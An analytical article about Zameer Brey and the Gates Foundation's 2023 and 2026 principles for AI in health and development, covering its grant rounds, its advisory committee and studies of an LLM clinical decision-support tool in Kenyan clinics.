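# Zameer Brey and the Gates Foundation's principles for AI

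## The published principles of 2023 and 2026

Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates set up the Gates Foundation, an American charity and one of the largest foundations in the world, to fight poverty and disease. In 2023 the foundation published six "first principles" for its own work with artificial intelligence (AI) in health and development. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, signed them, and in October 2026 he signed a newer statement on the same subject. Zameer Brey, a South African doctor, oversees the work of establishing the principles. He also leads the foundation's work on technology diffusion, or getting existing technologies into use where people need them.

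How the foundation interprets these principles now affects a good deal of money. According to Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026), it plans to spend at least 70% of its funding over the next 20 years on preventable deaths of mothers and children and on key infectious diseases. A third goal, reducing poverty, covers education in the United States and agriculture in poorer countries. AI is meant to support all three goals. In *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI*, Bishop (2026) reported a commitment of at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Suzman expected the figure to grow but said that savings from AI could not replace the billions that governments had cut from global health.

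### The task force and Zameer Brey

The foundation was paying for AI projects well before ChatGPT. In *The first principles guiding our work with AI*, Suzman mentions dozens of earlier investments in machine learning. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, changed his view of the possibilities. These AI systems learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Gates was more emphatic. In an early 2023 blog post that Beasley (2023) quotes in *Gates Foundation's global health tech chief on the future of AI use*, he ranked AI with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone.

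In March 2023 the foundation set up an internal Global AI Task Force. Suzman calls it a coordinating mechanism. Its members were to work out what part AI should play across the foundation's programmes and find a "safe, ethical, and equitable" way forward. He does not give it the power to approve or refuse a grant. He also promises an outside advisory committee on ethics and equity.

The principles followed within about three months, most likely in late May 2023, though the first days of June are a remote possibility. The photograph that accompanies them has the date 21 May 2023 in its file name, and Beasley was already quoting Suzman's statement on 9 June. The foundation still uses the photograph on *AI for Equity*, its main page about AI.

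Brey came to AI from medicine and public health. The Gates Foundation's official biography, *Zameer Brey*, lists a medical degree, an MBA, a doctorate in health systems and innovation and a master's degree in law, all from the University of Cape Town. Before joining the foundation in 2015, he worked as a systems analyst, a manager and a turnaround specialist, and advised South African ministerial committees. He sits on the board of Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town. He ran the foundation's tuberculosis programme in South Africa until the spring of 2023.

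Brey's undated biography gives his title as Deputy Director, Technology Diffusion. The same title appears under his name in the list of articles on a 2026 version of *AI for Equity*, but the article listed is an older one about grants, so this is weak evidence that his title has not changed since.

It is less clear how much of the wording is Brey's own. The foundation credits him with overseeing "the establishment of an external AI advisory board and guiding principles", which could describe the work of an author, an editor or a coordinator. Beasley interviewed him in early June 2023, when he had held the new post for only a few weeks, so the principles came out at about the time he arrived. The task force had existed since March, so he may have inherited a draft.

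### The risks behind the principles

Suzman spends about half of the 2023 text on reasons before he states any principle, and most of the reasons concern data. An LLM learns statistical patterns from its training data. If that data includes little from rural Malawi, for example, the patterns it learns for that area will be less reliable, and it will make more mistakes there. Suzman attributes this to marginalised communities having had no "seat at the table" when companies built the models. He expects higher error rates as a result, and a greater risk that the tools will repeat existing biases.

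The mechanism is plausible, and language is the clearest example. In *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment of September 2026, the Gates Foundation and its partners state that leading models effectively serve only a small percentage of the world's 7,000 languages, and warn that bad translations can lead to poor decisions. Suzman's 2023 text, however, contains no figures. He gives no error rate for any model, country or illness, so readers learn why the tools might fail poorer users but not how often.

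He also warns about misinformation and the misuse of information. He thinks misinformation is especially damaging in health. A mother who gets a wrong answer about a newborn's fever may act on it before any nurse hears of it. His broader concern is that AI will reach rich countries first and widen the gap between them and poor ones. Gates was still giving that warning three years later, when ABC News' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality; pledges $1B to expand access* (2026) reported the $1 billion pledge.

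### The six principles of 2023

**Adhere to our core values.** The foundation believes that everyone should be able to live a healthy life and reach their full potential, whatever the circumstances of their birth. Suzman concludes that its AI work should promote equity and opportunity for communities with few resources. He adds that AI can help "if its downsides are properly managed". Outsiders can do little to judge grants by this principle. A grant with no conceivable benefit to poor people would breach it, but almost any health or farming project would meet it.

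**Promote co-design and inclusivity.** Co-design means that the people who will use a tool, or be affected by it, help design it. Suzman writes that low-income countries must be "essential collaborators and partners" in designing programmes, and he acknowledges that low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) often lack the digital infrastructure that AI needs. The foundation also commits to investing in evidence on the responsible use of AI, gathered with the communities concerned. Outsiders can check whether these studies exist, who leads them and where.

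The promise of partnership is looser. Suzman sets no share of grants for researchers in LMICs and does not specify the stage at which users must be involved. He names countries as partners, but earlier in the same text he says the gains will come only if the beneficiaries themselves help develop the technology. A grant to a university in Nairobi would make Kenyans partners in the work without necessarily giving any patient or farmer a say in the design. Trevor Mundel, the foundation's president of global health, went further in an essay for Microsoft, where he wrote of empowering communities to "determine the safety and acceptable thresholds for system bias". That would let users decide how much error is too much, a power the 2023 principles do not give them.

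**Proceed responsibly.** Outsiders can test this commitment better than Suzman's others. He says the foundation will proceed by "starting with a confined set of use cases" and scaling up as the evidence builds. Someone with the list of grants and the dates of the trials could check whether the foundation paid for an evaluation before it paid for expansion. But Suzman does not say how many uses count as confined or what result would justify the next step, so a determined defender could reconcile nearly any pace with the wording. The jump from a first call for proposals with a budget of $3 million to a pledge of $1 billion would breach the commitment only if the evidence had not grown in between.

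The rest of the paragraph relies on existing law, industry standards and ethical guidelines, none of which he names. The foundation would have to comply with the law anyway, and compliance requires the least in countries with the weakest laws on data and medical software, which are often the countries where the foundation works.

**Address privacy and security.** Suzman's paragraph on this principle has the most practical detail of the six. He calls for regular privacy and security assessments and compliance with data protection law. Before anyone collects sensitive data, people should have given informed consent and should have a way to opt out and materials in appropriate local languages. An auditor could use this list to check, for example, whether a consent form exists in Hausa and whether the assessment predates the first patient record.

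Suzman writes that it "will be important" to conduct the assessments and "vital" to have the safeguards in place, but he does not say whether the foundation, its grantees or the companies that supply the models are responsible for doing so. Beasley took the principle to mean that the foundation itself regularly conducts the assessments, which is a natural reading but stronger than the sentence supports. Suzman also does not promise to publish the assessments, so an outsider could check the work only with the help of the people doing it.

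**Build for equitable access.** This principle is the shortest but perhaps has the largest implications. Suzman writes that equitable access is about "ownership, maintenance, and support" as well as distribution. Plenty of donated technology has failed because clinics received devices that nobody paid to repair. Similarly, a hospital could depend on a foreign company's AI model and be unable to afford the fees once the grant runs out. Contracts and licences would show who owns a tool and who pays to run it. Suzman raises "important questions" about access but does not say who should own what or propose any action for the foundation.

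**Ensure transparency.** Suzman connects this principle to the possibility that companies will make money from AI tools. He says "all of our grants are a matter of public record", and the foundation's website lists committed grants, so anyone can check the claim. A grant record shows who received money and for what, but it need not include the tool's error rate. The foundation also has a conflict-of-interest policy, but Suzman does not describe its terms. These would be worth knowing because Gates co-founded Microsoft and the foundation now has a $200 million partnership with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

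Suzman also thinks people should share data as a public good "to the greatest extent possible". A researcher could check whether the datasets are open, but the qualification allows many exceptions, and sharing data can conflict with the privacy principle. Records of pregnancies or HIV tests, for example, would be among the most useful data for testing a medical model but also among the most dangerous to release. Suzman does not say which principle should take priority.

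The wording of the six principles is a fair guide to how firmly each one commits the foundation. The foundation says "we will" do something only under co-design and responsible conduct, where it commits to collaborating, investing in evidence, following the rules and scaling up gradually. Under transparency, it describes what it already does. The privacy safeguards are the most specific items in the document, but it says only that they would be important, not who would carry them out.

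### What the 2023 text leaves out

Nothing in the first principles would stop a project. They set no error rate above which the foundation must withdraw a diagnostic tool, and do not define how large a difference in accuracy between two groups of patients would count as unacceptable bias. Suzman provides no procedure for complaints, including those from patients harmed by a faulty tool, and no penalty for a grantee who ignores the principles, although the promised advisory committee was to "provide accountability".

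Some of this is reasonable in a statement of principles. A single error limit for both crop advice and obstetric ultrasound would make no sense, and Suzman called the principles an initial approach that the foundation would refine with experience. But he could have required individual grant agreements to include limits without choosing the numbers himself. The principles leave the foundation to judge its own compliance.

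He also leaves out loss of control, the possibility that people will be unable to correct or stop advanced AI systems. All the dangers he discusses come from tools that work badly for poor people or never reach them. The omission was defensible in 2023, because the foundation was funding health and farming projects that applied other people's models, and it had little influence over how companies built them.

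By September 2026 Gates was talking about the larger problem in public. *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* (Pollard, 2026) reports that he told the foundation's annual Goalkeepers gathering, "We failed to build in the right human values," and extended the point to keeping human morality in control of what AI systems do. Some of the largest AI companies were then urging their industry to slow the development of advanced models. Suzman told Pollard that the foundation's work on languages must go "full speed ahead". He argued that this work would be worth doing even if AI stopped improving that day, because present models already leave so many people out. He was not calling for such a freeze, and he left it to governments to regulate the effects on cybersecurity and on children.

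That argument holds for language data. It is less convincing as a reason for the foundation to have no position on the models, because the foundation is no longer just a customer of the companies that make them. Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation are all members of the language coalition it announced that week.

### The statement of 2026

Suzman's newer statement for the Gates Foundation, *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), is dated 23 October 2026 and is first in the list of AI articles in the foundation's *Artificial intelligence Archives*. As late as May 2026, the foundation was still directing readers to the 2023 principles in its press release *Making AI work for more people* (2026). A copy of the foundation's *AI for Equity* page at an older web address lists the new statement and omits the old one. That copy may predate 23 October, in which case the new statement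 was online before its official date. The foundation therefore seems to have replaced the 2023 principles, as Suzman had said in 2023 that it might. Removing an article from a list does not withdraw a promise, though, and the 2023 principles remain the proper standard for grants the foundation made while they were its published policy.

Suzman opens the 2026 statement with the same belief as in 2023, that everyone should have the chance to reach their potential regardless of birthplace, but his account of the problem has changed. In 2023 he wrote that people in poor places missed the benefits of technology mainly because they lacked access to innovation. In 2026 he writes that a handful of wealthy countries have the data, infrastructure and markets behind AI, so largely the same people as ever shape the technology, profit from it and have a say in its future. This is closer to a complaint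 about power. If he is right, handing out finished tools will not be enough, and the 2023 statement should have given ownership more than two sentences.

He then draws lessons from the foundation's 25 years of work, and several of them line up with the earlier principles:

- On co-design, he wants the foundation to listen to communities and understand local realities before assuming solutions from outside. Listening asks less of the foundation than the joint design of 2023 did. On the other hand, he now speaks of supporting governments "as they define their own priorities", which would put more of the decisions in local hands.
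- On evidence, he calls for data systems that show whom a programme reaches and whom it misses. The stepwise rule of 2023 was about whether there was enough evidence to scale up. A count of users cannot answer that, since a tool may reach millions of people and give them poor advice.
- On access, he stresses local capacity, "so that progress endures", which takes up the old concern with maintenance and support. He adds that the foundation should create conditions for private companies to widen access. In 2023 the commercial interest of companies had appeared chiefly as a reason for transparency.

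These lessons are a preamble about experience, and privacy and transparency do not come into them.

The separate language commitment of September 2026 has firmer wording on data and ownership. In it, the Gates Foundation and its partners agree to gather data responsibly and with consent, to open non-proprietary data to every builder, and to set benchmarks and ensure that model makers use them. They also agree that value should flow back to the participating communities, partly through local ownership. The commitment is clearer than the 2023 principles about who should gain. It also lets companies keep their proprietary data closed, whereas Suzman had earlier asked for as much sharing as possible. According to Pollard, the coalition has 60 partners and hopes to reach more than 3 billion people within five years.

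## What Brey has said in interviews

When Beasley asked Brey about his new job in June 2023, he told her, "I just join dots." He starts from the problems of poor communities and looks for technology that fits them. As a doctor, he had seen that technology "deepens inequity" when developers ignore the setting in which people will use it, however good their intentions.

This is the reasoning behind the co-design principle, and Brey's version is easier to picture than Suzman's. A diagnostic tool that needs a steady internet connection will help hospitals in the capital but not a clinic without one. Nobody is worse off, but the gap between the two has grown. Brey gave more detail a few weeks later to the podcast host Chisa, in *Advancing Equality through AI and Cutting-Edge Technologies with Zameer Brey*. He said that more than 20 million people in South Africa rely on social grants, and that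 a trip across the city to collect medicine could take 20% or 25% of a month's income. He therefore wanted to offer care at places like taxi ranks and post offices. The foundation often asks people who have a disease how they would like to get their treatment, which is a start, though answering a survey is a good deal less than helping to design the service.

The first call for LLM proposals followed the same thinking. The foundation let applicants choose which problem to solve, because Brey wanted communities and researchers to set their own priorities. Applicants "must have given thought to" the safety and ethics of their approach, he told Beasley, and they had to avoid compromising anyone's privacy or repeating an existing bias. So the principles on privacy and responsible conduct applied from the first round, but in a weak form, since a competent grant writer could show such thought in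 one paragraph. These conditions probably mattered less than the advice winners would get during their projects. Brey told Chisa that researchers from Africa, South America and India would advise them on methods, gender and ethics.

Brey also said that there was "a lot of hype" about AI and that the foundation wanted to "lead with evidence", which restates the stepwise rule. Most of the uses for LLMs that he listed to Beasley were office work, and none involved diagnosing a patient. A model could write first drafts, take over repetitive administration, or help a government decide whether to spend 2% of its budget on tuberculosis supplies or on transport. His example outside office work was a farmer in Rwanda or Kenya who photographs an infested crop and gets advice on the pest.

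The first grants gave each project three months, which Brey told Chisa "is really not enough time to really robustly test something". Tuberculosis treatment usually lasts about six months, so a three-month pilot could show that nurses can use a reminder tool but not that more patients finish their pills. Brey hoped to find longer funding for the projects that did well.

### His own tests of AI models

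Brey sounds far more excited in Exemplars News' *It's an understatement to say AI will be a game changer*, the second part of a longer interview. It has no date, but he looks back on almost 50 awards under Grand Challenges, the foundation's programme of open calls for research proposals. He must therefore have given it after Gates Foundation's *Announcing $5 million in Grand Challenges AI grants to spur local innovation* (2023). Diagnosis was now at the centre of his case. He imagined a health worker holding a phone to a patient's chest and then asking a cardiologist to confirm what the phone had found. He had also been trying out models himself:

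- He described a typical patient with both tuberculosis and HIV. The model got the possible diagnoses and the treatment so wrong that, he said, a first-year medical student would have failed with the same answer. He then added one word, his location, and the model "got 85% of the diagnosis on the first try".
- He asked for a picture of a community health worker in Africa and got a white man wearing gloves. Brey had never seen a white male community health worker in Africa.
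- He photographed an X-ray, "not even a real case", and asked what was wrong. The model correctly found an effusion, a build-up of fluid, on the right side, and went on to list other possible diagnoses and explain how to investigate.

Brey's first test showed that the model could fail on a routine case of tuberculosis with HIV, which is worth knowing in a country where both are common, but one trial cannot show how often it fails. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and luck may have contributed to the improvement. Brey also knew the right answer, marked the model himself, and did not explain what the 85% measured. The X-ray is even weaker evidence. If it was a teaching image, it was probably an easy one, and it may have been in the model's training data.

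The effect of location is plausible, though. Suppose a set of symptoms is ten times as common in people with tuberculosis as in people without it. Where one patient in 1,000 has the disease, the symptoms raise the probability to about 1%. Where one in 50 has it, they raise it to about 17%. A doctor in the second place should have tuberculosis near the top of the list, but a model can't adjust for this unless it is given the location.

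Brey concluded that "we need more data", but his test points at least as much to a cheaper remedy. If adding one word fixed most of the answer, the model had already learned a good deal about tuberculosis in Brey's part of the world, and the question had left out a necessary detail. A clinic's software could add the country to every query. Developers would still need new data for things no model has learned, such as which drugs a district has in stock.

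All three tests used models that companies have since replaced, and researchers have run much larger comparisons. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* compared five later models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings*, experts scored 524 answers on 11 measures, and every model did better than the local clinicians on all of them. The best, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5 out of 5. These results make Brey's optimism about the technology look more reasonable than his own trials did, but they still concern written answers. To learn whether patients recover, researchers need a trial like *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which randomly assigned 103 Kenyan clinical officers to work with or without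 an LLM and counted treatment failures among 9,691 patients.

### Local data and voice

Brey wanted developers to train models on data from poorer countries, and warned of "garbage in, garbage out" if they did not. Suzman made the same argument about bias, but Brey, a doctor, used examples from medicine. Brey also saw language as a barrier, and told Exemplars News that there are 2,000 languages globally. That is closer to the usual estimate for Africa alone than to the 7,000 the foundation now cites, but the larger number strengthens his point.

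He cared about speech in particular, because a tool meant for a billion people has to work for those who can't read or type. Voice is harder than text because a typical system has to turn speech into words, find an answer and turn the answer back into speech, and each step needs examples in the right language. A mistake at the first step carries through to the others. If the software mishears the name of a drug, even a perfect medical model will give advice about the wrong drug.

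The size of the language problem also depends on the language. In the comparison of 524 answers, the models did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English and still beat the clinicians. But Kinyarwanda is Rwanda's national language and has more than ten million speakers. The result is little evidence of how models would do in a language with a tenth as many speakers and hardly any written medical material, and no evidence of how they would do with speech.

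### A "GAVI for compute"

Brey said he was "really disappointed" by how suppliers treated researchers in poorer countries who needed compute, the chips and cloud services used to train and run AI models. Suppliers told them to wait in a long line. Some researchers could not even rent computing power online, because they lacked a suitable credit card or foreign currency, or because providers had no interest in their countries. He compared this to the sale of COVID vaccines, where the richest buyers came first.

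Brey said one idea the foundation was considering was "a GAVI for compute". Gavi, which the foundation helped to set up in 2000, is an alliance that pools donors' money and many countries' demand to buy vaccines. A manufacturer will accept a lower price from a buyer who promises to buy large quantities for years, because the promise removes much of the risk of unsold stock. The foundation has used similar methods for medical tests. According to *NEWS* (2012), a digest in the *Journal of Global Health*, Cepheid said that year that it would offer its tuberculosis test at reduced prices in poorer countries. The foundation and three public funders committed to paying for purchases in 145 countries.

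Brey did not give Exemplars News a design, but a pool could save money in two ways. It could commit to renting chips for a year or more, which a laboratory with a three-month grant cannot do, and cloud companies charge less per hour for that commitment. It would also leave fewer chips idle. If 50 laboratories each needed eight chips for a tenth of the time and reserved their own, they would pay for 400 chips that stood idle 90% of the time. A shared pool of 80 chips, a fifth as many, could serve ten laboratories at once, which would be enough more than 99% of the time if the laboratories worked independently. Real deadlines cluster, so the pool would have to be somewhat larger. A single contract in dollars would also solve the problems with credit cards and currency, which might help some researchers more than a lower price.

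Vaccines are an imperfect model, however. A vaccine company with spare capacity can sell cheap doses to Malawi without losing sales in Germany. But when chips are scarce, a provider that sells Malawi an hour of computing cheaply cannot sell that hour at full price. The pool would also be a small customer. Mateen (2026), in *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails*, put venture funding for all African start-ups in 2025 at roughly $4 billion and noted that one AI company in San Francisco raised ten times as much. A pool would probably get an ordinary bulk discount. Donors would have to pay for any further discount, but Pollard reported that 26 of the 34 wealthiest nations had cut development aid in the previous year.

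Someone would also have to ration the chips. Gavi can estimate how many doses a country needs from its number of births, but compute needs can't be estimated that way, so a committee would have to choose between, say, a tuberculosis model and a chatbot for farmers. It would also have to stop people from reselling cheap chip time. Even if each country got a fair share, the compute could still be divided unfairly within it. Brey told Chisa that South Africans with medical insurance got COVID vaccines at five times the rate of those without. The best-connected universities could similarly take most of a country's compute.

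The scheme would only partly serve the equitable access principle. A laboratory that rents subsidised chips loses them when the subsidy ends. Patients' records may have to leave the country if the chips are abroad, and chips kept in the country need reliable power. Brey was once telling a journalist how exciting AI was going to be when his own lights went out.

### Bias and speed

After describing the white health worker, Brey told Exemplars News that bias was real but added, "I don't think that should be a reason why we slow down." He wanted developers to pay attention to bias as they built. Suzman had called for "care and caution", particularly for people whom earlier innovations had left behind. Brey had used wording closer to Suzman's when he told Chisa that there were serious biases in how AI tools portray women and marginalised communities, and that he wanted to approach them "with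 a level of caution".

There is a good case for his later position. Delay also harms people, and a flawed tool may be better than nothing for a patient who can't reach a cardiologist. Stopping work would not remove the bias either, because that takes new data and more testing. Brey also feared that developers would serve rich countries first because most of the capital is there. Those developers would have carried on if the foundation had paused.

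But a flawed tool can also be worse than nothing, if a false all-clear sends home someone who would otherwise have gone to hospital. False alarms do harm too, because they take up cardiologists' time in a country that has very few of them. Brey imagined the phone reporting a heart problem "with 90% accuracy". Suppose this means that it catches 90% of cases and clears 90% of healthy people, and that 1% of patients have the problem. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag nine of the ten who are ill and 99 who are not, so only about one referral in 12 would be correct.

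The two positions are compatible if Brey was talking only about building tools and Suzman about putting them into wide use. That distinction is sensible and would let the foundation collect language data as fast as it can while holding back a diagnostic tool that works worse for some patients. But Brey did not make it himself, and without it his remark is too broad, because a bias that changes a patient's treatment is a very good reason to slow down.

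Later evidence supports moving ahead with tests rather than at full speed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined a tool in African primary care. In 118 encounters (8%), the risk in the clinician's first notes was gone after the tool gave its advice. But clinicians took up harmful and helpful suggestions at different rates, and the study called for local safeguards and trials with patients. According to Digital Watch's *Transforming Health Systems with AI From Lab to Last Mile* (2026), Trevor Mundel argued for patience at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, warning that "completely focusing on fast might be slow". He gave the example of self-driving cars, where a single death can derail a whole programme.

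### "Verified AI" in 2026

Brey had spoken at a World Health Organization roundtable at the same summit a few hours earlier. Digital Watch's *Catalyzing Global Investment in AI for Health* (2026) has an automatic transcript, garbled in places, in which he describes four levels of evaluation. The first two seem to be whether the model works and whether the product works. The third is whether the tool fits into a clinician's day, and the fourth is whether patients' health improves. He thought investors had concentrated on the first two.

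His example of the third level was a tool with a button that offered AI assistance only after the clinician had made notes, written the prescription and counselled the patient. By then nobody wanted it. The developers moved the button earlier and "the results changed". The model could have been equally accurate throughout, so testing the model alone would have missed the problem.

He then asked the audience whether they would board a plane with a 99% chance of arriving safely, which would mean that every hundredth flight from Delhi crashed. In health care, he said, the standard should be "0% risk of failure". Taken literally, this would rule out every AI tool, every doctor and most medicines. It is more useful as a rule about particular errors, such as Brey's example of prescribing a drug to which the patient is allergic. Ordinary software can check each prescription against a list of allergies.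 At Mundel's session, the Indian company EkaCare demonstrated a system that replaced amoxicillin with clindamycin because of an allergy. This check fails if nobody has recorded the allergy, and no similar list exists for advice that is, in Brey's words, "fundamentally flawed in its logic".

He also wanted to replace the "black box" with a "glass box", so that a doctor could see what went into a model and why it reached its answer. This goes well beyond the 2023 transparency principle, which does not cover a model's reasoning. It is also difficult with LLMs, because the reasons they can write out for an answer are not necessarily what produced it.

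Brey's standard for errors has therefore become much stricter. The phone that was 90% accurate had kept him awake with excitement, but now 99% was not good enough. The two cases differ, though, because a cardiologist was going to check the phone's finding, and Brey made the later remark at a World Health Organization event, where speakers have reasons to stress safety. He also did not call for a slowdown in 2026. What he means by evidence has changed more clearly. In 2023 he wanted more of it, and by 2026 he was asking whether clinicians use a tool and whether their patients get better.

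On the day Brey spoke, the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) announced $60 million from the foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome for locally led evaluations of AI health tools. The first funding call covers mature tools that help with decisions in primary and community care. The studies will almost certainly find that the tools make some errors, and Brey has not said what error rate he would accept.

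## What the grants and trials show

In the second half of May 2023, at about the time Suzman published the principles, the foundation invited researchers to propose uses for large language models in low- and middle-income countries through Grand Challenges. Brey spoke for the foundation about this round, and his foundation biography mentions his work with colleagues to build evidence about AI. There is no public sign that he personally chose the winners or set the budget.

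### The 2023 grant round

The Gates Foundation's *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use* (2023) required each project to use GPT-4 or a model of similar ability, finish within three months and cost no more than $100,000. The foundation considered only proposals in which teams in low- and middle-income countries did most of the work, and it preferred those that sent at least 80% of the money to institutions there. It also excluded proposals with weak methods or no proper plan for checking the results.

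The foundation was less strict about users. It preferred that applicants involve the people a project was meant to help, but did not require it. The published rules listed failing to engage local or regional decision-makers as a reason for rejection, but not failing to engage patients, farmers or teachers. Suzman's co-design principle has the same weakness.

Applicants had about two weeks, and the Gates Foundation received more than 1,300 proposals, over 80% of them from LMICs. Two weeks is long enough to write up a plan but not to design a tool with its users. To build something for midwives, for example, a team would need to find some midwives, watch them work, show them a draft and change it. In two weeks, a new team could have done little more than ask a few midwives whether they liked the idea. The deadline did not rule out co-design, because a team that already worked with midwives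 could quickly describe years of joint work, but it favoured organisations with existing projects and someone free to write a proposal. The foundation also gave priority to projects that had completed a pilot. The three-month grants left teams without existing projects little time to catch up.

The foundation had planned to spend $3 million. According to GeekWire's *Gates Foundation selects 48 projects for AI Grand Challenge grants*, it raised the total to as much as $5 million and chose 48 projects, fewer than 4% of the proposals. The original budget would have paid for 30 projects at $100,000 each. The foundation used the extra money to fund more pilots rather than longer ones, although Brey thought three months was too short for a robust test.

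The winners came from 17 low- and middle-income countries. The African news site Condia counted 29 from Africa, 13 from Asia and six "American" ones, who were probably Brazilian, since Brazil is on the Gates Foundation's list of countries. The foundation had kept its promise at least on geography. One team in India planned to help frontline health workers manage high-risk pregnancies. Another wanted to tailor advice to individual smallholder farmers in Uganda, and a third to give rural businesswomen in Nigeria financial advice through a voice interface. These projects, along with teacher coaching in Mali, covered a much wider range than the "confined set of use cases" Suzman had described. The foundation limited money and time instead, which is a reasonable first step with a new technology.

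The winners were due to present their findings in Dakar in October 2023, less than three months after the foundation announced the awards, so any team that started at the announcement and used its full term would have had to present before it finished. Published results from the projects in India, Uganda and Nigeria are hard to find, and the foundation does not appear to have released an evaluation of the whole round. This is a serious gap because the round's stated purpose was to "build an evidence base". The 48 pilots could have taught other developers a lot about what goes wrong, but only if someone collected the failures as well as the successes.

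In 2023 Grand Challenges partners opened a second call, worth up to $5.5 million, according to The City Maker's *Gates Foundation celebrates 20 years of Grand Challenges with new investments*. Grand Challenges programmes in countries including Brazil, India and Senegal led the call, which covered only health. Grand Challenges (2024) announced more than 50 awards in July 2024. The partners had narrowed the subject, given local funders more control and kept the budget almost level. This fits the stepwise rule well, except that they probably opened the call too early to learn much from the first round.

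### The advisory committee

The foundation formed the outside committee that Suzman had promised, at least in name. In August 2023 it announced that Juliana Rotich, a Kenyan technology entrepreneur, had agreed to serve. Rotich co-founded Ushahidi, which mapped eyewitness reports of violence after Kenya's disputed 2007 election. Sakwa (2023), in *Safaricom's Juliana Rotich Joins Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation Board*, reported her appointment in September and quoted her as looking forward to working with "a global team of experts".

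There appears to be no public list of the committee's other members, and no published report, minutes or advice. Suzman's ethics and equity committee is probably the same body as the "AI Ethics and Safety Advisory committee" in the August announcement and what Rotich called the AI and Ethics Board. It may well meet regularly and give blunt advice in private, but outsiders can't tell whether it has ever opposed a grant.

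The committee also came too late to have much influence on the first round. Beasley reported in June 2023, after the deadline for proposals, that the foundation was still creating the committee, and Rotich's name became public at the same time as the winners' names.

A public list of members would also help with conflicts of interest. CIO Africa's *Juliana Rotich Gets Role In Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* noted that Rotich sat on the board of Atlas AI, whose software predicts crop yields in developing countries. Experts in a small field often have such ties, and there is no suggestion that hers caused a problem. But the foundation funds AI in farming, so it should publish its advisers' interests.

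### AI Consult in Kenya

The most useful evidence on the kind of tool the foundation now supports comes from Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors but diagnose and prescribe on their own. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks them for gaps and mistakes. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. The second version checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

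In *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026), Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, compared two studies of AI Consult and warned against celebrating too early.

Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran the study that had caused the excitement, and OpenAI gave Penda cloud credits and technical help with the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool's second version. Independent physicians reviewed notes from these visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where clinicians had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

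Okumu's other study was almost certainly *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which came out nine days before his article. Researchers from Kenyan institutes, Penda and the global health non-profit PATH had physicians review 1,469 consultations that used the system's first version from July to September 2024, with no comparison group. The reviewers judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 cases (7.8%), and in 67 of these (58%) clinicians included at least part of it in their final notes. Clinicians took up only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their first notes.

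The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Korom and colleagues counted the clinicians' errors with and without the tool, whereas the safety researchers counted the tool's own errors. A tool can prevent hundreds of mistakes and still introduce dozens. The studies also covered different versions of the tool. The 58% may overstate how gullible the clinicians were. When the safety researchers reviewed the most serious cases again, they found that the model had mostly failed to flag a mistake the clinician had already written, which would stay in the notes even if nobody read the advice.

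Penda's own quality team had audited 100 cases from the first version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the answers were harmful, a random sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing none. Penda's team must have used a more lenient standard than the outside physicians, or had easier cases. A funder that relies on its grantees' own safety checks could therefore miss harms that outside reviewers would find.

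### The trial the foundation paid for

The Gates Foundation paid for the randomised trial of the second version. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reported the results in June 2026. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

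Those raw figures slightly favour working without AI, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The adjustment could change the result this much because the balance between the two groups varied widely from clinic to clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is true only of the adjusted estimate.

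Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians was more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Their patients did not clearly do better, partly because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, as one of the researchers explained in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the tool. Yet only 4.3% of those patients said they were not feeling better. Most of the errors therefore had little effect on whether a patient felt better soon afterwards.

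Two weeks is also a short follow-up period. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a baby who seemed to have a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might have seemed fine on day 14, and a trial would have counted him as a success.

The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, with a sample big enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. A sample of that size could easily be too small to detect a more modest benefit. Bilal Mateen of PATH, a senior author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers and their partners decided not to extend their trial.

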